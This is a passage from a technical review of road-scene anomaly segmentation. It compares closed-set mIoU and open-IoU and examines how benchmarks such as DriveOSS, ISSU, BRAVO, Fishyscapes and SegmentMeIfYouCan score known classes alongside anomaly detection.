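The choice of metrics may explain some of the contrast with image classification. A rise in mIoU can come from sharper masks or from a single rare class, as with the trucks in Mask2Anomaly, and neither necessarily makes the network less confident about a box on the road. ImageNet accuracy does not measure how well a network outlines objects. The ResNets in the ImageNet experiment also differ mainly in size, while the road-scene comparisons change the type of encoder or attention. A closer test would train several sizes of one segmentation network on the same images and measure mIoU, AP and FPR95 for each, before and after outlier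 training.

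## What known classes lose once a threshold is applied

A post-hoc anomaly detector leaves closed-set mIoU unchanged only if the driving system doesn't act on its detections. The simplest way to act on them is to choose a threshold and relabel every pixel that scores above it as "anomaly". False alarms then remove correctly labelled pixels from the known classes, whether or not the network was retrained.

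### A worked example

Suppose a network labels 80 fence pixels correctly, misses 10, and labels 10 pixels of other classes as fence. The IoU for fence is 80/(80 + 10 + 10), or 80%.

Now a detector flags 16% of all known pixels, spread evenly over correct and incorrect labels. Of the 80 correct pixels, 67.2 keep their label and 12.8 are lost, which raises the number of missed pixels from 10 to 22.8. Of the 10 pixels wrongly labelled fence, 8.4 keep that label. The IoU falls to 67.2/(67.2 + 22.8 + 8.4) = 67.2/98.4, or 68%.

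False alarms are rarely spread so evenly. They tend to occur where the network is unsure, such as along the border between a fence and a wall, where many labels are already wrong. Flagging a mislabelled pixel does no further harm to its true class, which had already lost it, and removes a false positive from the class it was wrongly assigned to. The last row below assumes that the detector still flags 16 pixels, but that only 2 of them were labelled correctly. Of the rest, 8 were wrongly labelled as fence and 6 are fence pixels that the network had already missed.

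| Flagged pixels | Correct | Missed | Wrongly added | Fence IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 10 | 10 | 80% |
| 16, spread evenly | 67.2 | 22.8 | 8.4 | 68% |
| 16, mostly errors | 78 | 12 | 2 | 85% |

In the last case the threshold raises the IoU. This happens whenever the detector removes more than 1/IoU (here 1.25) wrong fence labels for every correct one. The loss therefore depends on which pixels the detector flags as well as how many.

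### Accuracy at different entropy thresholds

Chan and colleagues measured this loss for their DeepLabv3+ network before and after fine-tuning it with COCO outliers. They scaled the softmax entropy to between 0 and 1, replaced the labels of all pixels whose entropy was above a threshold, and computed mIoU over the 19 known classes on the Cityscapes validation images.

With a threshold of 1, which flags nothing, mIoU was 90% for the original network and 89% for the retrained one. Both scores stayed within a point of these values at thresholds down to 0.3. At 0.2, mIoU dropped by 5 points for the original network but only 3 for the retrained one, which left the retrained network level or slightly ahead. Retraining can therefore reduce the accuracy lost to thresholding, even though it lowers closed-set accuracy.

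This is probably because retraining also lowered the entropy of most known pixels, so fewer of them exceed a low threshold. The Lost & Found obstacle photographs show a similar pattern. Here an obstacle counts as found if the detector flags at least one of its pixels.

| Entropy threshold | Road flagged, original | Road flagged, retrained | Obstacles missed, original | Obstacles missed, retrained |
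|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.60% | 5.22% | 77 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 2.48% | 2.14% | 136 | 127 |
| 0.3 | 0.38% | 0.30% | 218 | 191 |
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.04% | 662 | 415 |
| 0.7 | under 0.01% | 0.01% | 1,511 | 879 |

At thresholds of 0.5 and above, the retrained network flags slightly more road than the original, but it misses far fewer obstacles.

The flat part of the mIoU curve suggests that known classes lose little accuracy, but this evidence is weakened because the network had trained on the Cityscapes validation images. A threshold of 0.3 also misses slightly more than half of the obstacle pixels in the original network, where their median entropy is 0.29.

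To catch 95% of the obstacle pixels, the original network would have to flag 35% of the road pixels and the retrained network 9%. Both figures exceed those in the first row of the table, so the threshold would have to be below 0.1, where mIoU is already falling steeply. The retrained network would flag only about a quarter as much road, which could easily outweigh a one-point loss in closed-set mIoU.

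Chan and colleagues' second step, the logistic regression that discards likely false alarms, restores some pixels' labels. At a threshold of 0.3, it cut the flagged share of the road from 0.30% to 0.06% in the retrained network. But it also discarded some correct alarms, which raised the number of missed obstacles from 191 to 308.

### Open-IoU and DenseHybrid

Cityscapes scoring skips void pixels, so Chan and colleagues' mIoU curve counts false alarms but not missed anomalies. Grcić, Bevandić and Šegvić (2022), in *DenseHybrid*, proposed a measure that counts both. They first set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of anomalous pixels, then relabel every pixel above it as "anomaly". For each known class, they compute

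open-IoU = TP / (TP + FP_open + FN_open)

TP is again the number of pixels of the class that are labeled correctly. FP_open counts all other pixels that are given the class's label, including anomalies that the detector missed. FN_open counts all pixels of the class that are given a different label, including "anomaly".

The final score is the mean over the known classes only. With a perfect detector it equals closed-set mIoU, so the gap between the two scores measures how much imperfect detection lowers the score. This would not hold if the mean included the anomaly class.

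Suppose the scene with the fence also contains a ladder, and the network labels 5 of the ladder's pixels as fence. Closed-set IoU excludes these pixels and stays at 80%. Without a detector, open-IoU is 80/105, or 76%. A detector that catches the whole ladder but also flags 16% of known pixels, spread evenly, lowers the fence's open-IoU to 68%.

The DenseHybrid detector combines an outlier head with the free energy E, which is high when there is little evidence for any known class:

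anomaly score = log p(outlier) + E

Grcić and colleagues argue that the outlier head and the free energy fail in different ways. The outlier head may miss anomalies that look unlike its training outliers, while the free energy, which is based on an estimate of how probable an image is, can give ordinary scores to some anomalies. On the Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation images, AP was 42.9% with the outlier head alone, 60.5% with the free energy alone and 63.8% with both. They fine-tuned the model on street scenes with pasted ADE20K objects.

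To measure open-IoU, a dataset must label both the known classes and the anomalies. In 2022, Grcić and colleagues found this only in the simulated StreetHazards images. They set the threshold on one test town, applied it to the other, and then swapped the towns. These are some of their results, in percent:

| Anomaly score | Trained with outliers | Closed-set mIoU | Open-IoU | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
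| Highest softmax probability | no | 65.0 | 35.1 | 27.9 |
| Highest logit | no | 65.0 | 41.2 | 22.5 |
| Energy fine-tuning | yes | 63.3 | 42.7 | 18.2 |
| Even probabilities on outliers | yes | 61.7 | 43.8 | 17.7 |
| Outlier head | yes | 66.6 | 33.9 | 56.2 |
| Outlier head times softmax uncertainty | yes | 66.6 | 43.6 | 30.9 |
| DenseHybrid | yes | 63.0 | 45.8 | 13.0 |

DenseHybrid's closed-set mIoU is two points below the original network's, but its open-IoU is 4.6 points above the best result from a formula on that network. Choosing by closed-set mIoU would favor the outlier head, which has the lowest open-IoU in the table when used alone. Multiplying the head's output by the softmax uncertainty raises open-IoU by almost ten points without changing any closed-set labels.

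Grcić and colleagues conclude that closed-set scores do not reflect most of a detector's effect on segmentation. The table supports this for StreetHazards, where retraining changed closed-set mIoU by at most 3.3 points, while applying the threshold lowered the score by 17 to 33. Detectors have improved since then. The supplement to *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (2025) lists 59.8% as the best open-IoU on StreetHazards.

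### DriveOSS

In *DriveOSS*, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) applied the same measure to real scenes recorded with lidar. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points, so segmentation labels points instead of pixels. The dataset has 12,661 frames from 52 driving scenes in clear, cloudy, rainy and snowy weather and at night. Its 19 known classes differ somewhat from those of Cityscapes. The anomalies include cardboard boxes, office chairs, ladders and shopping carts on or right next to the road. The team placed some there and came across others while driving.

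Yan and colleagues tested five standard formulas for scoring anomalies on several segmentation networks, along with LIDO, a lidar network that assigns labels and computes an anomaly score from its features. None of the networks trained on anomalies. Each method's threshold was chosen on separate validation scenes to catch 95% of anomalous points, and kept fixed for the test. The table gives selected test results, in percent. "Outlier IoU" is the IoU of the anomaly class.

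| Network | Anomaly score | Closed-set mIoU | Open-IoU | Outlier IoU | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIDO | Its own | 40.99 | 22.98 | 1.07 | 32.66 |
| LCPS, lidar only | Softmax entropy | 33.75 | 20.75 | 0.61 | 46.95 |
| LCPS, lidar only | Highest logit | 33.75 | 14.97 | 0.25 | 83.09 |
| LCPS, lidar only | RbA | 33.75 | 4.08 | 0.32 | 96.24 |
| LCPS, lidar and camera | Softmax entropy | 34.00 | 17.41 | 0.57 | 54.44 |
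| Mask4Former3D | RbA | 31.11 | 9.58 | 0.32 | 100.00 |
| P3Former | RbA | 29.58 | 8.36 | 0.51 | 45.94 |

LIDO has the best open-IoU, but this is 18 points below its closed-set mIoU on the same scenes. LIDO's outlier IoU of 1.07% means that only about one in 90 of the points it flags belongs to an unknown object. Anomalies cover only about 300 points per lidar frame, so even with a modest false-alarm rate, false alarms far outnumber them.

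Closed-set accuracy is a poor predictor of open-IoU here. With the lidar-only version of LCPS, open-IoU ranges from 4.08% to 20.75% depending on the formula, although the closed-set labels are identical. Adding a camera raised closed-set mIoU slightly but lowered the best open-IoU by more than three points. AP is also a poor predictor. Mask4Former3D with RbA has the highest AP, 12.57%, but it would have to flag nearly every point in the test scenes to catch 95% of the anomalous ones.

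The loss also varies between classes. LIDO's IoU fell only from 96.8% to 94.0% for buildings, but from 58.6% to 17.1% for cyclists and from 70.3% to 0.2% for traffic signs. Traffic signs alone account for 3.7 of the 18 points lost in mean IoU. P3Former with RbA and lidar-only LCPS with entropy have about the same FPR95, but IoU for cars fell from 61.6% to 2.1% with P3Former and from 61.5% to 41.5% with LCPS.

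The formulas add at most 0.25 milliseconds per frame to networks that take between 51 and 180 milliseconds, but most of them give a much lower open-IoU than LIDO. LIDO takes 68 milliseconds for both tasks, which is faster than lidar-only LCPS. However, it did not lead on the validation scenes, where lidar-only LCPS with entropy had an open-IoU of 26.28%, slightly above LIDO's 25.69%.

### New surroundings and the threshold

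LIDO's closed-set mIoU was 58.35% on ordinary validation scenes without anomalies and 40.99% on the known points of the test scenes, before any threshold was applied. False alarms did not cause this 17.4-point drop. The test scenes come from routes that the training scenes do not cover, and only 47% of the test frames show clear weather, compared with 71% of the ordinary validation frames. Applying the threshold lowered mIoU by another 18.0 points, to 22.98%. Comparing this figure directly with 58.35% would make the detector look about twice as harmful as it was.

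But the two losses are linked, because unfamiliar surroundings also make known objects look anomalous. *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (Laskar, Vojir and colleagues, 2025) introduced ISSU, a dataset of Indian road photographs that can be used to test this. ISSU has its own training images, so the same detector can be trained on either Indian roads or Cityscapes.

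Laskar and colleagues tested UNO, the mask-based detector with an outlier class, with two training sets. When UNO was trained on Indian roads, closed-set mIoU was 73.7% and open-IoU was 68.4%. When it was trained on Cityscapes, closed-set mIoU fell to 68.1% and open-IoU fell to 12.0%. Switching to Cityscapes therefore lowered the score by less than 6 points before the threshold was applied and by more than 56 points after. Some of the 18 points that LIDO lost to the threshold in DriveOSS may likewise be due to the new surroundings.

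### Is a 95% catch rate too harsh?

UNO's open-IoU of 12.0% comes from a threshold at which it flags 93% of all known pixels as anomalous, and no one would use a detector that way. Grcić and colleagues chose a threshold that catches 95% of anomalies to ensure high safety standards, but a car that detects anomalies almost everywhere can't drive safely.

Laskar and colleagues therefore also report open-IoU at the threshold where the detector flags 5% of known pixels. The table gives results in percent at both operating points for the static ISSU images. The row for SAFe, which computes its scores and labels from frozen encoders, comes from Delić and colleagues.

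| Detector | Training images | Closed-set mIoU | Open-IoU, 95% of anomalies caught | Known pixels flagged | Open-IoU, 5% of known pixels flagged | Anomalies caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA without outliers | ISSU | 73.1 | 36.4 | 73.4 | 66.4 | 93.6 |
| RbA with outliers | ISSU | 72.9 | 67.8 | 3.9 | 66.5 | 95.9 |
| UNO | ISSU | 73.7 | 68.4 | 3.0 | 65.9 | 96.9 |
| UNO | Cityscapes | 68.1 | 12.0 | 92.9 | 65.6 | 79.1 |
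| PixOOD | ISSU | 65.8 | 47.8 | 39.4 | 60.9 | 50.9 |
| SAFe | ISSU | 64.5 | 23.7 | 17.7 | 45.6 | – |

With 5% false alarms, UNO trained on Cityscapes loses only 2.5 points of mIoU and catches 79% of anomalous pixels. The supplement to *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* explains why mIoU collapses when the threshold is set to catch 95%. UNO and RbA, when trained on Cityscapes, catch about 80% of anomalous pixels with at most 15% false alarms. Lowering the threshold further catches almost no more until most of the image counts as anomalous. The detectors classify the remaining anomalies as known objects with high confidence, and these few anomalies determine the score at 95%.

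The first two rows show how much open-IoU can depend on the choice of threshold. Training RbA with outliers lowered closed-set mIoU by 0.2 points and raised open-IoU at a 95% catch rate by 31 points. When the threshold is set to allow 5% false alarms instead, the two versions have open-IoUs of 66.4% and 66.5%. At that threshold, the version trained without outliers catches 93.6% of anomalous pixels, and it would have to flag almost three quarters of the known pixels to reach 95%. Outlier training helps with the hardest anomalies, but a developer who could accept a 93% catch rate would see little difference in segmentation accuracy.

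Setting the threshold at 5% false alarms can lower open-IoU more than setting it to catch 95% of anomalies. UNO trained on Indian roads catches 95% of anomalies with only 3.0% false alarms, so allowing 5% lowers its open-IoU from 68.4% to 65.9%. A 5% rate is also high for a car, since it amounts to about 100,000 pixels in a Cityscapes-sized image.

SAFe loses far more mIoU than its false alarm rate would suggest. If its false alarms were spread evenly, as in the fence example, flagging 17.7% of known pixels would lower mIoU from 64.5% to about 55%, but mIoU fell to 23.7%. One likely cause is SAFe's last step, which gives road, sidewalk, terrain, vegetation and sky the lowest anomaly score in the image, so the false alarms must fall almost entirely on the other 14 classes. If those five classes cover two thirds of the known pixels, more than half of the pixels in the other 14 are flagged,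 and these 14 classes make up almost three quarters of the weight in mIoU. The same step improves AP and FPR95 in most of SAFe's tests, since these scores count pixels regardless of class.

### What each measure is good for

Closed-set mIoU is the right measure of whether retraining has damaged a segmentation network. It needs no threshold, and it distinguishes a network that confuses fence with wall from one that only raises too many alarms. It may also be enough for a system that keeps the original label alongside the alarm, since such a system could still treat a flagged cyclist as a cyclist, but with extra caution. Liu and colleagues' view that false alarms are separate from segmentation accuracy fits this kind of system.

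Open-IoU is more relevant if the alarm replaces the label, because it scores the labels the rest of the car receives. It also reflects the benefit of retraining that lowers closed-set accuracy by a point or two but prevents many false alarms, as in DenseHybrid.

However, open-IoU is a poor measure of whether the detector works. Laskar and colleagues point out that a detector can avoid any drop from closed-set mIoU by never flagging anything. The formula would still give a small drop, since every missed anomaly is a false positive for some known class. But anomalies make up only about 2% of the pixels in the static ISSU images, so the drop could be smaller than a useful detector would cause. Open-IoU at a fixed false alarm rate therefore means little without the share of anomalies caught. Yan and colleagues report outlier IoU separately for a similar reason. In DriveOSS, with RbA, adding a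 camera to Mask4Former3D raised open-IoU from 9.58% to 11.27% but lowered outlier IoU from 0.32% to 0.21%.

Reporting results at several thresholds would address much of the objection to the 95% catch rate. *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation* reports the false positive rate at catch rates of both 90% and 95%, and Chan and colleagues plotted mIoU across all thresholds. A similar curve of open-IoU against the catch rate would show whether a detector's open-IoU falls gradually or, like UNO's, drops sharply as the last few anomalies are caught.

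Even such a curve would treat all lost labels alike. If the car brakes for anything flagged, a cyclist labelled "anomaly" is much safer than one labelled "road", but open-IoU counts both as the same error. At the very edge of an empty road, labelling the road "anomaly" is a worse error than labelling it "sidewalk", because the false alarm could make the car brake unnecessarily.

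## Which benchmarks ask for both scores

Fishyscapes listed mIoU beside AP from 2019, but this never became standard practice across benchmarks. Of the nine earlier road-anomaly datasets that Laskar and colleagues compare with ISSU, eight have labels that only separate anomalies from everything else. The ninth, StreetHazards, also labels the known classes, but its scenes are simulated. BRAVO, a challenge run by the French laboratory valeo.ai, is the main competition in which losing closed-set accuracy can lower a method's rank.

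| Benchmark | Outputs scored | Ranking | Can lower mIoU cost a place? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes | Anomaly scores, plus mIoU on Cityscapes | AP | No, but the table shows mIoU |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan | Anomaly scores | Mainly AP and component F1 | No |
| BRAVO 2024 | Class labels and confidence | Combined index | Yes |
| ISSU | Class labels and anomaly scores | Several tests, no overall ranking | In two of the four tests |

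### SegmentMeIfYouCan has no mIoU

*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) labels every pixel as anomaly, not anomaly or void. All 19 Cityscapes classes share the label "not anomaly", so the labels can't be used to compute the IoU for a single class such as fence. On the obstacle track, everything outside the road is void, so a false alarm on a fence doesn't affect the score.

The two main metrics are AP and a component F1 score, which counts connected regions instead of pixels so that small obstacles matter as much as large ones. An obstacle counts as found if its overlap with the flagged regions exceeds a set share. At a share of 50%, entropy maximisation found 211 of the 388 obstacles, missed 177 and produced 158 false regions, so

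F1 = 2 · 211 / (2 · 211 + 177 + 158) = 55.7%

The benchmark averages this score over shares from 25% to 75%.

*Segment Me If You Can*, in which Chan, Lis and colleagues present the benchmark, gives example code that saves one anomaly map per image and no class labels. A network could label every car "train" and keep its rank, as long as its anomaly scores stayed the same.

Entropy maximisation ranked first in both of the original results tables. The tables mark it and SynBoost as methods that use outlier data. They don't show that entropy maximisation retrains the segmentation network, which lowers mIoU by about one point, while SynBoost leaves the network unchanged.

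Chan, Lis and colleagues recommend building on a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes, but participants may use any network and any training data. Hermann Blum, who led the work on Fishyscapes, is also one of SegmentMeIfYouCan's four lead authors, so the team knew of the earlier practice.

### How the BRAVO index combines the two tasks

BRAVO began in October 2023 as a workshop on testing self-driving systems, with a session for the challenge. Another workshop at the same conference ran a similar competition on MUAD, the simulated dataset that Gao and colleagues later used. According to *The Robust Semantic Segmentation UNCV2023 Challenge Results* (2023), the competition's organisers encouraged participants to submit class labels with confidence maps, and ranked them on both segmentation and anomaly detection.

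*The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) sets out the rules of the 2024 BRAVO challenge, which drew nearly 100 submissions. Participants had to supply a class label and a confidence value for every pixel of each image, and low confidence served as the anomaly score.

The organisers then computed two scores. "Semantic" is the harmonic mean of six metrics on pixels of known classes. One is mIoU, and another is the calibration error, the gap between how confident a network is and how often it is right. The remaining four measure how well confidence separates correct labels from wrong ones. "OOD" is the harmonic mean of AP, AUROC and FPR95 for detecting anomalies. Metrics for which lower is better, such as FPR95, enter as 100% minus their value. The final ranking uses

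BRAVO index = 2 · Semantic · OOD / (Semantic + OOD)

PhyFea, an entry that retrains a segmentation network with rules about physically possible layouts, scored 66.3 on Semantic and 22.5 on OOD. The index is the harmonic mean of the two scores, 2 · 66.3 · 22.5 / (66.3 + 22.5) = 33.6. This is lower than their ordinary average of 44.4 because a harmonic mean stays closer to the lower value.

These are some results for networks trained only on Cityscapes. The mIoU, in percent, is an average over scenes with bad weather, darkness and artificial changes such as raindrops on the lens.

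| Network | mIoU | Semantic | OOD | BRAVO index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 with a linear decoder (winner) | 76.7 | 69.8 | 88.1 | 77.9 |
| DINOv2 with a Mask2Former decoder | 78.2 | 49.7 | 92.1 | 64.5 |
| PixOOD with a separate DeepLabv3 | 43.2 | 58.7 | 64.0 | 61.2 |
| Ensemble of three networks | 73.9 | 64.3 | 58.2 | 61.1 |

PixOOD finished just ahead of the ensemble even though its mIoU was almost 31 points lower. Closed-set accuracy has little weight in the index because mIoU is only one of six metrics in one of the two halves. If the winner's mIoU alone fell by ten points, its index would fall by about one point. A one-point drop in the index could easily change the order of PixOOD and the ensemble, but the winner would still be first because it led the next team by 16.7 points.

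The winning team also tested the network in the second row. It has a higher mIoU than the winner and detects anomalies better, with an AP of 84.1% against 81.7% and an FPR95 of 4.5% against 12.9%, but its index is 13 points lower. The team's paper, *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge* (2024), points out that mIoU is the only semantic metric that doesn't depend on confidence, and this network is poor at detecting its own mistakes on known classes. A developer who cares about correct labels and unknown objects, but not about confidence on known classes, would choose it over the winner.

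One confidence value can serve both purposes if anomalies get the lowest confidence, mislabelled known pixels come next and correctly labelled pixels get the highest. The Mask2Former version separates anomalies well but does not rank its own errors far enough below its correct labels.

### One network in four sizes

The winning team's experiments also come close to a test that was missing from the earlier evidence on whether better segmentation networks are better at detecting anomalies. The team trained DINOv2 encoders of four sizes with the same linear decoder and no outliers. Vu and colleagues list both scores for each, in percent:

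| Encoder size | mIoU | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 66.5 | 58.9 | 20.2 |
| Base | 71.7 | 70.6 | 15.1 |
| Large | 75.9 | 76.7 | 15.0 |
| Giant | 77.6 | 74.3 | 15.3 |

As the encoder grows from small to large, segmentation and detection improve together, as Vaze and colleagues found for image classifiers. The giant encoder gains 1.7 points of mIoU over the large one but loses 2.4 points of AP. Pre-training matters even more than size. A small encoder pre-trained only on ImageNet reached 44.9% mIoU and 30.0% AP, both far below the scores of the small DINOv2 encoder.

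Across all submissions to the challenge, however, the Semantic and OOD scores were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). The submissions differ in architecture, training images and how they compute confidence, and any of these differences could hide a correlation that appears when only model size changes.

### Labelling known classes and anomalies together

ISSU has labels for 19 known classes and for anomalies, and Laskar and colleagues derive four tests from them. The obstacle test covers only road and anomalies. The anomaly test merges the known classes into one, as SegmentMeIfYouCan does. The closed-set test excludes the anomalies. The open-set test keeps all 20 labels and yields open-IoU.

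No single method has the best score on every metric. On the ISSU images taken from consumer dashcam video, EAM, a Mask2Former detector by Grcić, Šarić and Šegvić, has the highest AP (45.2%) when trained without outliers and the highest closed-set mIoU (59.5%) when trained with them. PEBAL has the highest open-IoU at a 95% catch rate (46.2%), although its AP is only 23.6%.

Because each detector's scores come from the same images, the results also show what training with outliers does to both tasks. This table gives results for the static images, in percent, with all networks trained on Indian roads:

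| Detector | Outliers in training | mIoU | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | no | 73.1 | 75.7 | 73.4 |
| RbA | yes | 72.9 | 79.1 | 3.9 |
| EAM | no | 73.4 | 77.1 | 5.9 |
| EAM | yes | 73.8 | 76.8 | 4.2 |
| PEBAL | no | 73.1 | 69.9 | 9.2 |
| PEBAL | yes | 72.9 | 64.5 | 4.4 |

With outliers, FPR95 fell for all three detectors, and mIoU changed by at most 0.4 points. PEBAL lost almost seven points of mIoU when Nayal and colleagues adapted it to Mask2Former. The much smaller difference here suggests that their settings caused most of that loss, rather than PEBAL's basic idea. The outliers didn't always improve AP, which fell by more than five points for PEBAL.

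*GOSS* (2022) gets both kinds of label without new annotation by splitting the existing classes of Cityscapes and COCO-Stuff, a more fully labelled version of COCO, into known and unknown ones. The drawback is that the "anomalies" are ordinary objects left out of training. If a developer relabels a class as void but keeps its images in the training set, the network still sees the objects, so *Segmenting Known Objects and Unseen Unknowns without Prior Knowledge* (2022) removes those images.

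In one of BRAVO's six subsets, an image generator painted unknown objects into 656 scenes based on the Cityscapes validation set. The original labels still apply to the rest of each scene, so the organisers can measure both tasks there. They can't do so on BRAVO's images of real anomalies, which come from SegmentMeIfYouCan and lack class labels.

### Clean images or the same images

Fishyscapes takes mIoU from ordinary Cityscapes images and AP from images with anomalies. This is a good way to check whether retraining has damaged a network, because developers can compare its mIoU with many published Cityscapes scores. But this mIoU doesn't measure accuracy in the conditions where the detector has to work. Laskar and colleagues report that most Mask2Former networks reach an mIoU of about 83.5% on Cityscapes but only about 73% on ISSU, even when trained on Indian roads.

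Clean images contain no anomalies, so they also can't show how an anomaly affects the labels around it. If a network labels 300 road pixels next to a pallet as sidewalk, the error lowers the IoU of road and sidewalk on an image with both kinds of label. When a paper takes its two scores from different datasets, they may also come from different versions of the network, and readers can't tell from the results alone. BRAVO avoids this on the painted scenes by scoring the labels and confidence values from a single submission.

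Even when both tasks are measured on the same images, a low mIoU may reflect unfamiliar streets instead of damage from retraining, as in DriveOSS. Telling the two apart requires the original network's score on the same images. Every labelled test image in ISSU contains an anomaly, while a car spends most of its time on roads without one, so the test doesn't directly measure how often a detector would raise an alarm on an ordinary drive.

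Joint labels do not cover every object. In ISSU, unknown objects count as anomalies only if they are on the road or within about two metres of it. Common objects outside the 19 classes, such as auto-rickshaws, are marked void, so a network can label an auto-rickshaw "car", "truck" or "anomaly" without affecting either score.

### What the leaderboards disclose

SegmentMeIfYouCan cannot measure mIoU for any entry, because neither its labels nor the submitted maps allow the calculation.

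Fishyscapes is harder to judge because unofficial copies of its results differ. Wizwand's *Unexpected Obstacle Detection on Fishyscapes Static (test)* lists 12 results dated July 2021, all with an mIoU. HyperAI's *Anomaly Detection On Fishyscapes L F*, which covers the Lost & Found part, has columns for AP and FPR95 but none for mIoU. It also mixes scores from two sets of images. The void classifier's AP of 10.3% comes from the hidden test images, while the 36.6% for standardized max logits comes from the validation images. These copies are too incomplete to show how many recent entries report mIoU.

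Rank on the Static list also has little to do with how well a method detects anomalies. Wizwand sorts the list by mIoU, so image resynthesis comes first with an mIoU of 81.4% and an AP of 29.6%. An entry with an AP of 96.8% comes ninth because its mIoU is 79.6%. Seven of the 12 entries have an mIoU of 80.3%, the same as the original DeepLabv3+ network, which shows only that their detectors did not change the predicted labels.

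Newer work has not made joint scores standard. *OoDIS* (2024) relabels the anomalies in Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan so that researchers can test whether a detector separates one unknown object from another, but it doesn't add labels for the known classes. The 2025 review by Shoeb and colleagues compares methods on the obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan and on LostAndFound-NoKnown, neither of which labels the known classes individually. Readers therefore rely mostly on developers to report how much retraining reduces closed-set accuracy. The RPL, RbA and Mask2Anomaly papers give mIoU before and after training, while *OoDDINO* includes no closed-set score.

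### Arguments for and against joint scoring

The main argument for joint scoring is that a car needs both outputs at once. Laskar and colleagues argue that a network must be tested on known and unknown objects together to establish whether it is suitable for real roads. This is convincing for a single network that does both jobs, because high AP is of little use if the same network has stopped recognising cyclists.

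Joint scoring also removes an incentive to sacrifice accuracy on known classes. In RbA's training, a 20% chance of pasting in an object gave slightly better detection than a 5% chance, but a lower mIoU. A developer competing on AP alone should therefore choose 20%. If both scores are reported, the developer has to weigh the better detection against the lower mIoU and might reasonably choose 5%.

These arguments are weaker when the detector is a separate system. A car could run one network for segmentation and another for obstacles, and the obstacle network would have no mIoU. The mIoU column would then describe whichever segmentation network the team paired with it. SegmentMeIfYouCan's open rules suit such detectors, and one of the original entries for its obstacle track erases parts of the road and paints them in again. For a separate system, the extra computing time would be a more informative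 second score than mIoU.

Another objection is that full labelling takes too much work. Laskar and colleagues needed seven annotators for two months, after training each of them to reach 95% accuracy on Cityscapes labels. But a small test set requires less work. At the Cityscapes rate of about an hour and a half per image, fully labelling the 427 test images of SegmentMeIfYouCan would take about 640 hours, or 16 weeks for one full-time annotator. Labelling might be slower than this, since the anomaly track's photographs come from all over the world and many objects do not fit the Cityscapes classes neatly.

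A combined index hides which task a method does badly. PixOOD and the ensemble have almost the same BRAVO index, but PixOOD is better at detecting anomalies and the ensemble is better at segmenting known classes. PhyFea has a higher Semantic score than either, but its index of 33.6 makes it look poor at both tasks. Vu and colleagues also publish the two component scores, so readers who look beyond the ranking can see these differences. *Segmenting Known Objects and Unseen Unknowns without Prior Knowledge* instead reports separate quality scores for known and unknown objects and uses them to study the trade-off.

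A benchmark could also keep AP as the ranking score but admit only methods whose mIoU stays within, say, one point of the original network's. This would penalise retraining that damages closed-set accuracy without favouring teams that start from a stronger segmentation network. Each team would have to submit its network from both before and after retraining.
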